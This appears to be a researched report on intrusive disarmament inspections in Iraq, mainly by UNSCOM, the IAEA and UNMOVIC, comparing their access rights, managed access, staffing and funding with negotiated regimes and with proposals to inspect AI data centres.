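# Intrusive inspection regimes for disarmament: design, access rights and deterrence record

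## What an intrusive inspection regime is and how Iraq came under one

An intrusive inspection regime lets outside inspectors, rather than the state they inspect, choose much of what they examine and when. They enter the state's territory, visit places its government may not want them to see, and check its statements about its weapons work. The fullest example is Iraq. From 1991 to 1998 the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear industry around the world, uncovered and dismantled a secret nuclear weapons programme. UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected Iraq alongside the IAEA for about four months before the 2003 invasion. Some researchers now propose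 on-site inspection of the large data centres where companies train AI models.

### Correct and complete declarations

Inspection normally begins with a declaration, a state's formal account of its relevant materials, equipment, sites and activities. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, a US government laboratory, an IAEA inspector calls the declaration the start of any verification regime and says Iraq's "was not the most reliable".

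A state's declaration has to be both correct and complete. It is correct if what the state has declared is true, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Rockwood explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that, in nuclear terms, correctness means the state has not diverted its declared nuclear material to weapons, and completeness means it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

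Checking correctness is laborious but bounded. Inspectors take the state's own list, go to the places on it, count and measure what they find, and compare. For completeness they have no list. The claim covers every building, warehouse and stretch of desert that the state did not mention, and a team that finds nothing at a hundred sites still cannot be certain about the next one. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA until 1997 and later UNMOVIC, conceded that no safeguards system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. ("Safeguards" is the IAEA's term for its checks on civil nuclear material.)

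Some governments have concluded from this that the IAEA should not try. Rockwood, who spent 28 years in the agency's legal office, replies that inspectors can look for signs of hidden work, and that finding none can support a conclusion with high confidence, though not absolute proof. This seems right, but it depends heavily on how widely the inspectors may search. Finding no signs means little if the host chose where they looked. Blix illustrated this with the old joke about the man who looks for his lost key under the street lamp because it is easier to look there.

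Before 1991 the IAEA inspected only a few nuclear facilities in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992) reports that they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, together occupying not much more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, told PNNL that the earlier inspectors had gone to only two or three facilities, under heavy escort.

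On 27 November 1990, with Iraqi troops in Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards in Iraq, a finding that a British minister relayed to Parliament (*HC Deb 04 December 1990 vol 182 c62W*, 1990). The count may well have been right, but it covered only that material. In July 1991 Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, in various chemical forms, that it had never reported. It also declared work on three methods of enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, bomb material. *Timeline IRAQ* (Baute, 2004) reports that much of the clandestine work had gone on at the Tuwaitha nuclear site itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared.

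Rockwood attributes this failure to the agency's practice, not to its legal authority. The model text for safeguards agreements, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971, obliges the agency to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material, and the drafters explicitly rejected a proposal to confine inspection to what a state reports. The agency nonetheless judged each facility separately and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the state. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, extends the blame to governments in general, which assumed that treaty members would keep their word. Rockwood also grants that the standard agreement gives inspectors few tools for checking whether a state has declared everything, which limits what they can find.

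### Disarmament, monitoring and deterrence

Disarmament here means finding the weapons, stocks and dedicated plants that a state already has and destroying or removing them, a task that can in principle end. Ongoing monitoring means checking that permitted facilities do not turn to prohibited work, and it has no natural end because the factories stay open. The UN's plan of May 1991 for Iraq had three stages, which UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) lists as gathering information, disposing of weapons and facilities, and monitoring future compliance. In practice the stages overlapped, because from 1994 UNSCOM kept resident monitoring teams in Baghdad while its visiting teams were still pursuing disarmament.

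Monitoring is necessary because much of the relevant equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and prohibited uses. Iraq made biological warfare agents at a plant for foot-and-mouth disease vaccine, and botulinum toxin at a pilot plant for single-cell protein, a foodstuff grown from microbes. An inspector who finds a fermenter in such a building still needs to know what the operators are growing in it and what they will grow after the inspectors leave.

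An inspectorate can detect a violation that has already happened, or deter one by making the government expect to be caught and punished. Deterrence is harder to demonstrate because detection produces evidence, such as a photograph or a soil sample, while the absence of a violation may have other causes. Baute, who ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq, admits that the deterrent effect is hard to measure but judges that inspection there was quite effective in preventing prohibited activity on any significant scale. He is not a disinterested witness, and the economic sanctions in force throughout may also have restrained Iraq, so the inspectors' contribution is less certain than he suggests.

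Governments also monitor each other remotely. National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote collection used for verification. They do not require the observed state's permission, and in Iraq they guided inspectors on the ground. Thorne recounts that soon after the first IAEA team left in May 1991, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects outside Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic enrichment, a method the United States had used in its wartime bomb project, and the second team spent its mission trying to find them. Photographs were much less useful when no team could follow them up. Satellite images helped the IAEA prepare for its return after 1998, but Baute found them far from sufficient to establish whether nuclear work was going on.

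### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member state, cut off almost all trade with Iraq, and in early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the ceasefire terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, Iraq had to give up, under international supervision, its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the sanctions would stay until it had done so. Iraq accepted the terms three days later.

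The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the biological, chemical and missile work to UNSCOM. The IAEA already had trained inspectors and analytical laboratories, but UNSCOM had almost nothing to build on. The treaty banning biological weapons contained no inspection system, diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, and no international regime covered missiles. UNSCOM therefore had to develop its procedures while carrying out inspections. The two bodies' work also partly overlapped, since UNSCOM had to assist the IAEA and designate undeclared sites for nuclear inspection.

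The inspection bodies started quickly and with few staff. Blix formed the IAEA's Iraq Action Team on 15 April with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. A 35-member inspection team reached Iraq a month later, and UNSCOM carried out its first inspection in June. Baute recalls that people generally expected the whole job to take a few months, and Resolution 687 set its deadlines in days.

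The inspections lasted more than seven years and ended with questions still open. Iraq's first nuclear declaration, on 18 April 1991, denied that it had any nuclear material usable in weapons. By 7 July, after inspectors had photographed a convoy of trucks loaded with enrichment equipment, Iraq had admitted to a large enrichment programme. It denied for four years that it had an offensive biological programme. It admitted the research in July 1995, and admitted the weapons only after Hussein Kamel, the official who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August. Cooperation broke down in 1998, and the inspectors withdrew on 16 December, hours before American and British air strikes.

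A gap of nearly four years followed. The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999 to replace UNSCOM, but Iraq refused to let it in. The IAEA returned in January 2000, but only under the ordinary safeguards agreement that Iraq had signed as a member of the NPT. It checked declared material, which an IAEA account published by the Acronym Institute describes as several tons of yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) and other natural uranium, with some low-enriched uranium. The agency made clear that such a visit could not show whether Iraq was covertly seeking nuclear weapons. Fourteen months earlier, it had had the authority to inspect far more of the country.

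In September 2002, with the United States openly threatening war, Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. UNMOVIC and the IAEA worked there from November until March 2003, when they withdrew ahead of the US-led invasion. The IAEA had by then reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and investigators who searched after the invasion found none either.

### Imposed and consensual inspection

The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to order measures against a threat to peace, from sanctions to military force, whether or not the state concerned agrees. A 2021 overview in The Conversation describes Resolution 687 as a condition for ending hostilities, not a negotiated agreement. Iraq's government formally accepted the resolution, but it did so after being defeated, under embargo and with foreign aircraft over its territory. In May 1991 it exchanged letters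 with the UN on the inspectors' rights and immunities.

Treaty inspection depends on consent. Governments negotiate the rules before anyone has caught them in a violation, often accept the same duties as their neighbours, and usually keep the right to withdraw. SIPRI's *Iraq*, a fact sheet written while UNSCOM still existed, says that most arms control regimes assume compliance and describes UNSCOM as the most intrusive verification regime ever devised.

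The IAEA can ask a state hard questions even when inspections rest on that state's consent. In September 1991 the agency's member states asked it to verify the completeness of South Africa's nuclear inventory under an ordinary safeguards agreement, and in 1993 its board told North Korea that access to additional sites was "essential and urgent". The board could find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, but it could not compel compliance, because sanctions and force were the Council's responsibility.

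Imposing the regime also had drawbacks. Iraq had never wanted it, and UNMOVIC's history describes Iraq as trying to "claw back concessions at every opportunity", including on access terms that the resolutions had already settled. A government that has chosen inspection may at least have its own reasons to want a clean report. The inspectors' rights also depended on the Council's willingness to enforce them, which declined as its members came to disagree over sanctions. Iraq is therefore good evidence about what inspectors can do with very wide powers, but much weaker evidence about whether any government would grant such powers freely.

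### Why some researchers want to inspect AI data centres

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). FLOP/s measures how fast a machine performs them. The largest models need so many operations that developers spread the work over thousands of AI chips, specialised processors that run together for months in data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why this hardware is of interest. An agreement would ideally ban dangerous AI development directly, but nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule, so large training runs serve as a stand-in. Chips are also physical objects with a narrow supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one Taiwanese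 firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Seven of the eight proposed verification schemes they compare include on-site inspectors. One such proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that even a perfectly verified limit on training operations could miss the risk that prompted it.

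Nearly the same two tests of a declaration apply to large-scale compute. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as violations require less compute.

No victorious coalition is going to dictate terms to the United States or China, as one did to Iraq. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats verification as a possible area of cooperation between them. Official talks have not gone nearly that far. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026 the two governments planned to discuss ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. An emergency notification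 mechanism that they had discussed in September was not yet working.

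## Writing the mandate and the inspectors' rights

Any inspection regime rests on a mandate, the legal text that sets out what inspectors may do and what their host must allow. The Security Council and UN officials wrote the mandate for Iraq in instalments during 1991: Resolution 687 in April, an exchange of letters with Baghdad in May, Resolution 707 in August and Resolution 715 in October. Much of what they added after April responded to what Iraq had done since.

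### Resolution 687 and the May letters

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its banned weapons and materials. Its most far-reaching provision allowed inspection of both the sites Iraq declared and "any additional locations" UNSCOM designated, so Iraq could no longer put a building out of reach by leaving it off a list, as it had done at Tuwaitha before the war. This power also covered nuclear sites. In *Disarming Iraq*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Phillips (2002) claims that UNSCOM designated sites over Blix's objections several times. Phillips was arguing for a harder line on Iraq and had a low opinion of Blix, but the arrangement meant that a cautious IAEA could not narrow the nuclear search by itself.

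The Council also required Iraq to hand its chemical and biological weapons to UNSCOM for destruction, and to place any nuclear material usable in weapons under the IAEA's exclusive control for removal. Iraq could destroy its own missiles under UNSCOM's supervision. These requirements extended to laboratories and factories, so that Iraq could not surrender its weapons and keep the means to replace them. On 11 April the Council's president recorded Iraq's acceptance of these terms as "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions".

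Resolution 687 gives the inspectors no explicit right to fly their own aircraft, read records, take samples or interview people. Letters between the UN and Iraq in May filled some of these gaps. Inspectors could travel anywhere in Iraq without advance notice and enter any site, above or below ground, so Iraq would not have time to empty a building before they arrived. They could photograph or keep any relevant item and copy records, since a state that has hidden equipment may still have the invoices for it. They could also take samples of any kind, because a scrubbed room can still hold traces of what people made in it. They could send the samples abroad for analysis, so they did not have to rely on Iraqi laboratories.

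The letters also protected the inspectors. Inspectors had a right to their own radio and satellite links, so the host could not lawfully cut a team off from New York or Vienna. They had the immunities of UN personnel, which barred the Iraqi police from arresting them for their work or seizing their papers. Neither protection was complete in practice. Phillips reports that Iraqi agents monitored UN radio frequencies, tapped telephones and bugged hotel rooms. He quotes David Kay, an IAEA inspector, on threatening telephone calls, ransacked rooms and slashed tyres.

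### What Resolutions 707 and 715 added

In late June 1991 Iraqi guards kept IAEA inspectors out of a military site, and trucks carried enrichment equipment away. The UN Security Council sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. According to a United Nations chronology, Iraq promised the mission that inspectors would have immediate access to sites and the right to stop and inspect moving vehicles. On 15 August the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which made these promises obligations.

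*UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991), a US government wire report, reproduces the text, in which the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transportation. Vehicles were presumably included because of the trucks. Iraq also had to stop moving or destroying relevant material without UNSCOM's prior consent. It had been secretly destroying weapons and their records, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review of the whole inspection effort, concludes that this made a full accounting impossible.

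Iraq also had to declare all its nuclear programmes, including any that it called civilian, and halt all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. It could then no longer explain away a suspicious laboratory as peaceful research. The Council ended Iraq's ownership of the nuclear items due for destruction or removal, so Iraq could not claim them back.

Resolution 707 let the inspectors fly aeroplanes and helicopters anywhere in Iraq, for surveillance as well as transport, from airfields of their choice. Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, explains in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that when inspectors travelled by road, Iraqi officials could watch the convoy leave and radio ahead to sites in its path. The right to fly should have removed that warning, but did so only in part. On 6 September 1991, Iraq blocked the first team that intended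 to use helicopters, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. In April 1992, it called for a halt to surveillance flights and referred to possible danger to the aircraft and pilot. The Council then reaffirmed the right to fly.

Iraq's air defences made surprise inspections harder, a practical problem that no resolution could remove. UNSCOM had to announce its flights so that nobody shot them down, and Iraq knew from each announcement that an inspection might be coming. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's Action Team in Iraq, adds in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the helicopters carried an Iraqi observer pilot and that their crews filed flight plans in advance. Duelfer estimates that UNSCOM conducted hundreds of "no notice" inspections and that perhaps a handful truly surprised the Iraqis.

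Neither Resolution 687 nor Resolution 707 contains an explicit right to interview people. The nearest provision is Iraq's duty under Resolution 707 to answer the inspectors' questions fully and promptly, but it does not specify who answers or who else may be in the room. UNSCOM agreed that Iraqi government "minders" could sit in. Duelfer calls this a mistake, and recalls junior workers shaking with fear at the thought of departing from the official line. American diplomats tried to fix this in 2002. MEED's *Main points of US draft resolution* records a provision for interviews inside or outside Iraq, at the inspectors' discretion. The Council adopted it that November in Resolution 1441, together with a right to exclude Iraqi observers.

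In October 1991, the Council passed Resolution 715, which approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry in case Iraq waited for the inspectors to leave and then resumed its weapons programmes. According to the UN's summary of *Security Council resolution 715 (1991)*, UNSCOM continued to designate additional sites for inspection and overflight. In the debate, a speaker who opposed the plans told the UN Security Council that they amounted to "a new type of occupation", and that other countries might be next. No other country has since been placed under such a regime, but the warning fairly describes how these powers look to a government that imagines being subject to them.

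### The same rights in negotiated regimes

Governments that negotiate inspection for themselves have granted much less. The comprehensive safeguards agreement is the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members that don't have nuclear weapons. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is a voluntary supplement that IAEA members drew up after Iraq to help the agency find undeclared work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The comparison also includes two defunct agreements between Washington and Moscow, the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and START I of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear forces.

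| Regime | Who chooses the site | Notice | Right of refusal | Scope | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq | UNSCOM, for the IAEA as well as itself | None on the ground; flights announced | None | Any area, facility, equipment, record or vehicle | Experts serving the UN, mostly on loan from governments |
| IAEA comprehensive safeguards | The IAEA, among declared facilities; a special inspection can go further | Usually 24 hours or a week; some routine visits unannounced | None for agreed routine access; a special inspection needs the state's agreement, though the IAEA board can demand urgent action | Nuclear material and records, normally at agreed points in a plant | IAEA staff whom the state has accepted |
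| IAEA Additional Protocol | The IAEA | 24 hours, or two for a building on a site inspectors are already visiting | Limited: at some locations a state that cannot give access must try to answer by other means | All of a nuclear site, related mines and factories, and environmental sampling elsewhere | IAEA staff whom the state has accepted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection | The member that makes the accusation | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | None, but the host can restrict what inspectors see | Facts relevant to the suspected violation, inside a set boundary | OPCW inspectors, with an observer from the accuser if the host agrees |
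| INF and START I | The other party, mainly from an agreed list | Typically 16 hours before arrival, with the site named afterwards | None for listed sites | Missiles and other treaty-limited items, and spaces large enough to hold them | Nationals of the other party |

The American and Soviet inspectors could surprise their hosts with their choice of base, but they mostly chose from bases the hosts had listed. Such inspections test whether a declaration is correct but do little to show that it is complete. To find undeclared military sites, each side relied mainly on its satellites, which could spot missile bases far more easily than laboratories.

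The challenge inspection comes closest to UNSCOM's power to choose sites. It can reach any place in a member's territory, declared or not, military or civilian, and the host cannot lawfully refuse. It is weaker because a government must make a formal accusation before anyone can go, whereas UNSCOM's own staff could pick a site because a purchase order looked suspicious. The host also has considerable control over what happens after the team arrives.

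### Managed access, step by step

Managed access is a set of agreed ways for inspectors to answer their question while the host shields secrets that have nothing to do with it. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed it because challenge inspectors might turn up at a missile factory, an intelligence office or a company's most valuable plant. The procedure runs against a clock:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member executive council, and explains its suspicion. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Otherwise the team goes.
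2. The director-general tells the accused state which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they reach their point of entry.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
4. Within 24 hours of their arrival the host must accept the boundary that the accuser drew round the site or propose a different one. Within 36 hours it must bring the team there.
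5. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they have up to 72 hours at the site to settle it, after which the host's version stands. The host must in any case give some access inside the accuser's boundary within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
6. The inspectors then have 84 hours on the site, unless the host agrees to more.

During those 84 hours the two sides negotiate access to particular rooms and objects. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must allow as much access as it can, and if it gives less than full access,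 it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way. If a host covers a machine, for instance, inspectors might ask to sample the drain beneath it.

Together, the limits give a determined host five days between learning the site and letting inspectors in. Phillips quotes Richard Spertzel, a former UNSCOM biological inspector, as saying that 24 hours would be enough for any country to hide even "smoking gun" evidence of a biological weapons programme. The delay matters less at a chemical factory, where pipes and drains are hard to clean or remove, and inspectors can ask about vehicles recorded leaving the site. For documents or a small laboratory, five days is a serious weakness. The negotiators accepted it so that military sites could be included at all.

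### A specific mandate or an open one

UNMOVIC's reviewers found the wording of Resolution 687 too loose. Language about respecting Iraq's rights and sovereignty suggested limits on the inspectors' power to go anywhere at any time, which had seemed beyond challenge. Iraq contested visits to "sensitive" sites, intelligence and security offices, and presidential compounds. Inspectors' requests to see depots of conventional munitions led to a further dispute over the mandate's scope, because it dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The reviewers prefer a mandate that is as specific as circumstances allow and that changes when they do, because both sides will probably exploit loose wording. They also doubt that the power to go anywhere will be a model for other regimes, since it came out of a war.

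Phillips draws the opposite lesson from the same events, arguing that inspections are worth doing only on an "anytime-anyplace" basis because the host learns from each negotiated restriction where to hide things. His main example is the 1998 agreement on Iraq's presidential sites, under which diplomats accompanied the inspectors and Iraq received notice of their visits. Iraq had named eight such sites, some with hundreds of buildings, and Phillips feared it could name more.

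The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The 1998 restrictions concerned where inspectors could go, and there Phillips has the stronger argument, since any exempt category of site gives the host somewhere to hide things. Yet his demand for interviews without Iraqi observers calls for a more specific clause. UNSCOM accepted minders despite the sweeping language of 1991, because neither of the two resolutions specified who could attend. The Iraqi record seems to favour a mandate that lets inspectors go anywhere and specifies what they may do there.

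Inspectors who are free to choose any site must still judge which searches are worthwhile. Kelley remarks that politicians can easily write blanket authorities, and recalls that in 1992 informants claimed highly enriched uranium was buried in Iraqi graveyards. The Action Team had the right to dig, but it had assessed that Iraq never mastered producing such uranium, and inspectors had already accounted for all that Iraq had imported. Digging up unspecified graves on so weak a tip would have outraged the public for little purpose. According to Kelley, such stories still leaked to the press, and opponents of the inspections cited them to portray the teams as timid. An unlimited mandate also gives inspectors no obvious point at which they can say they have searched enough. Kelley recalls American pressure as late as 2003 to keep minor "unsettled issues" open so that inspections would continue.

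South Africa is the strongest example of inspections working under negotiated limits. When it invited the IAEA in 1993 to verify that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, the two sides agreed that inspectors would not investigate the programme's foreign suppliers or its military delivery systems. Kelley, who carried out the weapons inspection there, reports that these limits did not prevent a resolution. However, South Africa had already decided to disarm and wanted people to believe it. In Iraq, the same limits would have put off limits the import records that helped inspectors reconstruct its programmes.

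Governments also become less willing to support open mandates when their own sites would be inspected. In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with mandatory short-notice inspections of a very wide range of sites. By 1991 it had retreated from that proposal, largely out of concern for its secret military facilities, and the eventual compromise was the elaborate timetable of managed access.

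The harder a mandate is to amend, the more its drafters have to settle in advance. The Security Council could leave many details of Resolution 687 open until Iraq exploited them. It did not need Iraq's consent to amend the mandate, so it could close the gaps within about four months. Treaty members usually need each other's consent, and a member that benefits from a gap has no reason to help close it.

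### Rights that fall out of use

Inspectors can also lose a right without anyone amending the text. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA may call for a special inspection when routine ones do not provide enough information. Kelley argues that the agency has forfeited this right by not using it for about 50 years, with two exceptions he considers minor. In 1992 Romania admitted past violations and invited the inspectors itself, and in 1993 North Korea refused one.

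The IAEA still has the legal right to conduct special inspections. Its board reaffirmed the right in February 1992, and nothing in the agreements cancels a power because it has gone unused. Politically, though, the agency is closer to having forfeited the right. The longer it goes without a special inspection, the more a request for one looks like an accusation, and Kelley thinks fear of the resulting crisis explains the agency's reluctance. For example, after Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007 that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, Syria allowed one visit to the site, in 2008, and then refused the agency's requests for more. The agency pressed for access for years without invoking a special inspection.

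IAEA inspectors have instead turned to what they call transparency visits, which a state grants voluntarily and often in private. Kelley finds these visits useful and describes one from February 2004, when he and a colleague went to Syria to investigate an American accusation and settled it quietly. These visits suit a state that wants to clear its name, but a state with something to hide can refuse them without breaking any rule.

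As of 2025 no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection, although members had publicly accused each other of violations and the OPCW had trained for the task. An accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources, provoking a counter-demand, and handing the accused a propaganda victory if the team finds nothing. A guilty state has a fair chance of that victory because it has five days to clean up. The right to request an inspection may still deter some governments, since they cannot be sure it will stay unused, but there is no record of use from which to judge.

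In Iraq the inspectors weakened their access rights by agreeing to exceptions. Phillips notes that in September 2002, days after offering to readmit inspectors "without conditions", Iraq announced that it would not abide by any new resolution that altered its earlier agreements with the UN. It had begun to treat each past concession as an entitlement. The Security Council overrode those agreements in Resolution 1441, which, according to a UN press release, gave inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional and unrestricted access". An American threat of invasion helped the inspectors recover what they had conceded. Few other inspectorates will have such help, which supports Kelley's advice that they should not give rights away.

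The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, 20 in each of the first three years, and did not require a reason for any of them. This kept the inspection rights in use, because a visit implied no particular suspicion and neither government had to weigh the risk of a diplomatic crisis before sending a team.

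## Staffing, funding and protecting the independence of the inspectorate

Inspectors' legal rights are of little use without people, equipment and money. UNSCOM, which had to start work within weeks, borrowed nearly all of these from governments. During the years Iraq kept it out, UNMOVIC hired its own staff and bought most of its own equipment, largely because dependence on governments had helped to discredit UNSCOM. UNMOVIC itself produced the fullest comparison of the two. Its reviewers are frank about several failures, but they were judging their own organisation's design.

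| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experts on loan, mostly on their governments' payroll | UN employees on fixed-term contracts, plus a roster of specialists for short missions |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; others learned on the job | Several weeks for every inspector before deployment |
| Equipment | Mostly loans and gifts | Mostly its own, with a few specialised items on loan |
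| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of oil revenue | A share of oil revenue, under an annual budget |
| Organisation | The same experts inspected and assessed | Separate divisions for operations and analysis |
| Governments' intelligence | Information went both ways | Inward only, through one office |

### Borrowed experts and hired ones

Secondment, in which a government lends an employee and keeps paying the salary, gave UNSCOM expertise it would have struggled to recruit. Few people have produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or put them into weapons, and they come from a handful of states. In the early years many governments sent their best experts. The IAEA's Action Team also depended on seconded staff. It had no specialists in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, so Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States lent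 people who had followed Iraq's purchases for years. According to Kelley, they arrived looking for machines with particular serial numbers. He thinks the Action Team would almost certainly not have found Iraq's enrichment facilities without them.

The lending governments also decided whom to send and for how long. Over time, they tended to offer less experienced people. An inspector who knew a factory was often unavailable for the follow-up visit, and the replacement spent much of the mission learning about the site and its staff. UNSCOM kept a small core of regular inspectors, but its reviewers wanted a larger one.

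UNMOVIC combined a permanent headquarters staff with a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries. Because UNMOVIC owned its instruments, inspectors could practise on them before using them in Iraq. They also had common written procedures for tasks such as taking samples, whereas UNSCOM's chief inspectors had often used whatever methods they knew from home. The mix of nationalities made it harder for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

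Governments could also use the demand for independence to weaken inspections. According to a forum report from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, some members of the Security Council wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC, and Blix resisted. UNMOVIC retained about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The report also argues that the resolution creating UNMOVIC gave the Council a much larger role in managing it. UNMOVIC therefore gained independence from the countries that lent staff but came under closer supervision by the Council, on which several of those countries sat.

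Inspectors hired on UN contracts can still lack the right experience. In 2002 the Action Team asked Germany for candidates, and the request went out as a call for "physicists". Most who replied were young high-energy physicists who knew nothing about weapons programmes or engineering. Kelley blames both the Action Team's wording and the German response. He wants inspectors with broad industrial experience, as does Hatt, who served for about three years as a British member of UNSCOM's advisory commission. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), Hatt suggests mixing people from commercial industry, who know how a factory runs, with military staff who know how weapons are assembled.

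Two of Kelley's cases show why nuclear expertise was insufficient. In Libya, he and a colleague visited a biological plant and could establish only that it was not nuclear. In Iraq, there were rumours that a huge dam under construction near Mosul was cover for nuclear work. The Action Team brought in a consultant from the US Bureau of Reclamation, a dam-building agency, who found nothing suspicious. An inspectorate cannot employ every specialist it might need, so even a well-funded one has reason to maintain a roster of outside specialists and accept some staff on loan.

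### Paying for inspections

UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told the Security Council in October 1991 that he had no approved budget and only short-term posts. Governments donated vehicles, six helicopters with crews, and money, which the UN matched from frozen Iraqi assets in the United States. Hatt recalls that UNSCOM often feared going bankrupt and more than once sent "begging bowls" round to governments. He doubts that the shortage of money ever stopped a major task, but it took up the leadership's time and probably reduced the scope of some inspections.

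In 1996 Iraq accepted a scheme that let it sell oil if the proceeds went into a UN account, mainly to buy humanitarian goods. UNSCOM received 0.8% of the revenue, which let it pay for aircraft that governments had previously lent. UNMOVIC later inherited the arrangement. The funding still depended on the Council renewing the scheme every six months and on Iraq continuing to export oil. The Washington Institute's report describes UNSCOM as financially independent, but this is a fair description only of its later years.

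Dependence on donors also affected the credibility of the inspectors' findings. Governments gave UNSCOM free satellite images that had already been interpreted, which saved work but let critics question whether the conclusions were UNSCOM's own. By 2003 UNMOVIC could buy commercial images showing details about 60 centimetres across and interpret them itself, although it still accepted free surveillance flights.

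Hatt maintains that some governments were able to give UNSCOM money and equipment without others coming to see it as controlled by its donors. UNMOVIC's reviewers disagree, describing a strong perception that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, had compromised UNSCOM. The reviewers' account seems more accurate, since even Hatt, whose government was a leading supporter, concedes that espionage allegations eventually destroyed international confidence in UNSCOM.

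### Separating fieldwork from analysis

UNSCOM's small headquarters staff both carried out inspections and assessed the results. They knew the sites at first hand, but after 1994 they were so busy preparing the next mission that they had little time to study what earlier ones had brought back. UNMOVIC created one division to plan and run inspections and another to compare their findings with import records, satellite images and outside tips. UNSCOM teams from different weapons disciplines had sometimes arrived at the same site together, or reached a supposedly new site only to learn that colleagues inspected it regularly. UNMOVIC's single planning office was also meant to prevent this.

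UNMOVIC planned to rotate staff between the divisions so that inspectors would learn how analysts used their data and analysts could judge how reliable it was. The plan failed because, from November 2002, UNMOVIC was inspecting at full speed while writing in-depth reports for the Security Council, and the two divisions competed for the same few experienced people. The reviewers suggest that rotation might have worked once the roster inspectors had gained experience, but the inspections ended too soon to test this. A new inspectorate would probably need to recruit more senior people than either inspecting or reporting requires by itself, or accept that one will suffer in a crisis.

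The inspectorates also struggled to keep the knowledge they had gathered. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC never had a fully reliable registry, and both had documents go missing. The IAEA did worse with its South African inspections. According to Kelley, it lost the daily files in the late 1990s, found some in 2008 and shredded them.

### Why governments wanted information back

Inspectors in a large country need outside help to decide where to look, and other governments may hold intercepted messages, informants' reports or a supplier's sales records. A government that passes on a tip wants to know whether the tip was correct, so that it can judge its informant and send better information next time. It may also want to know what else the inspectors saw, especially if it is considering bombing the country.

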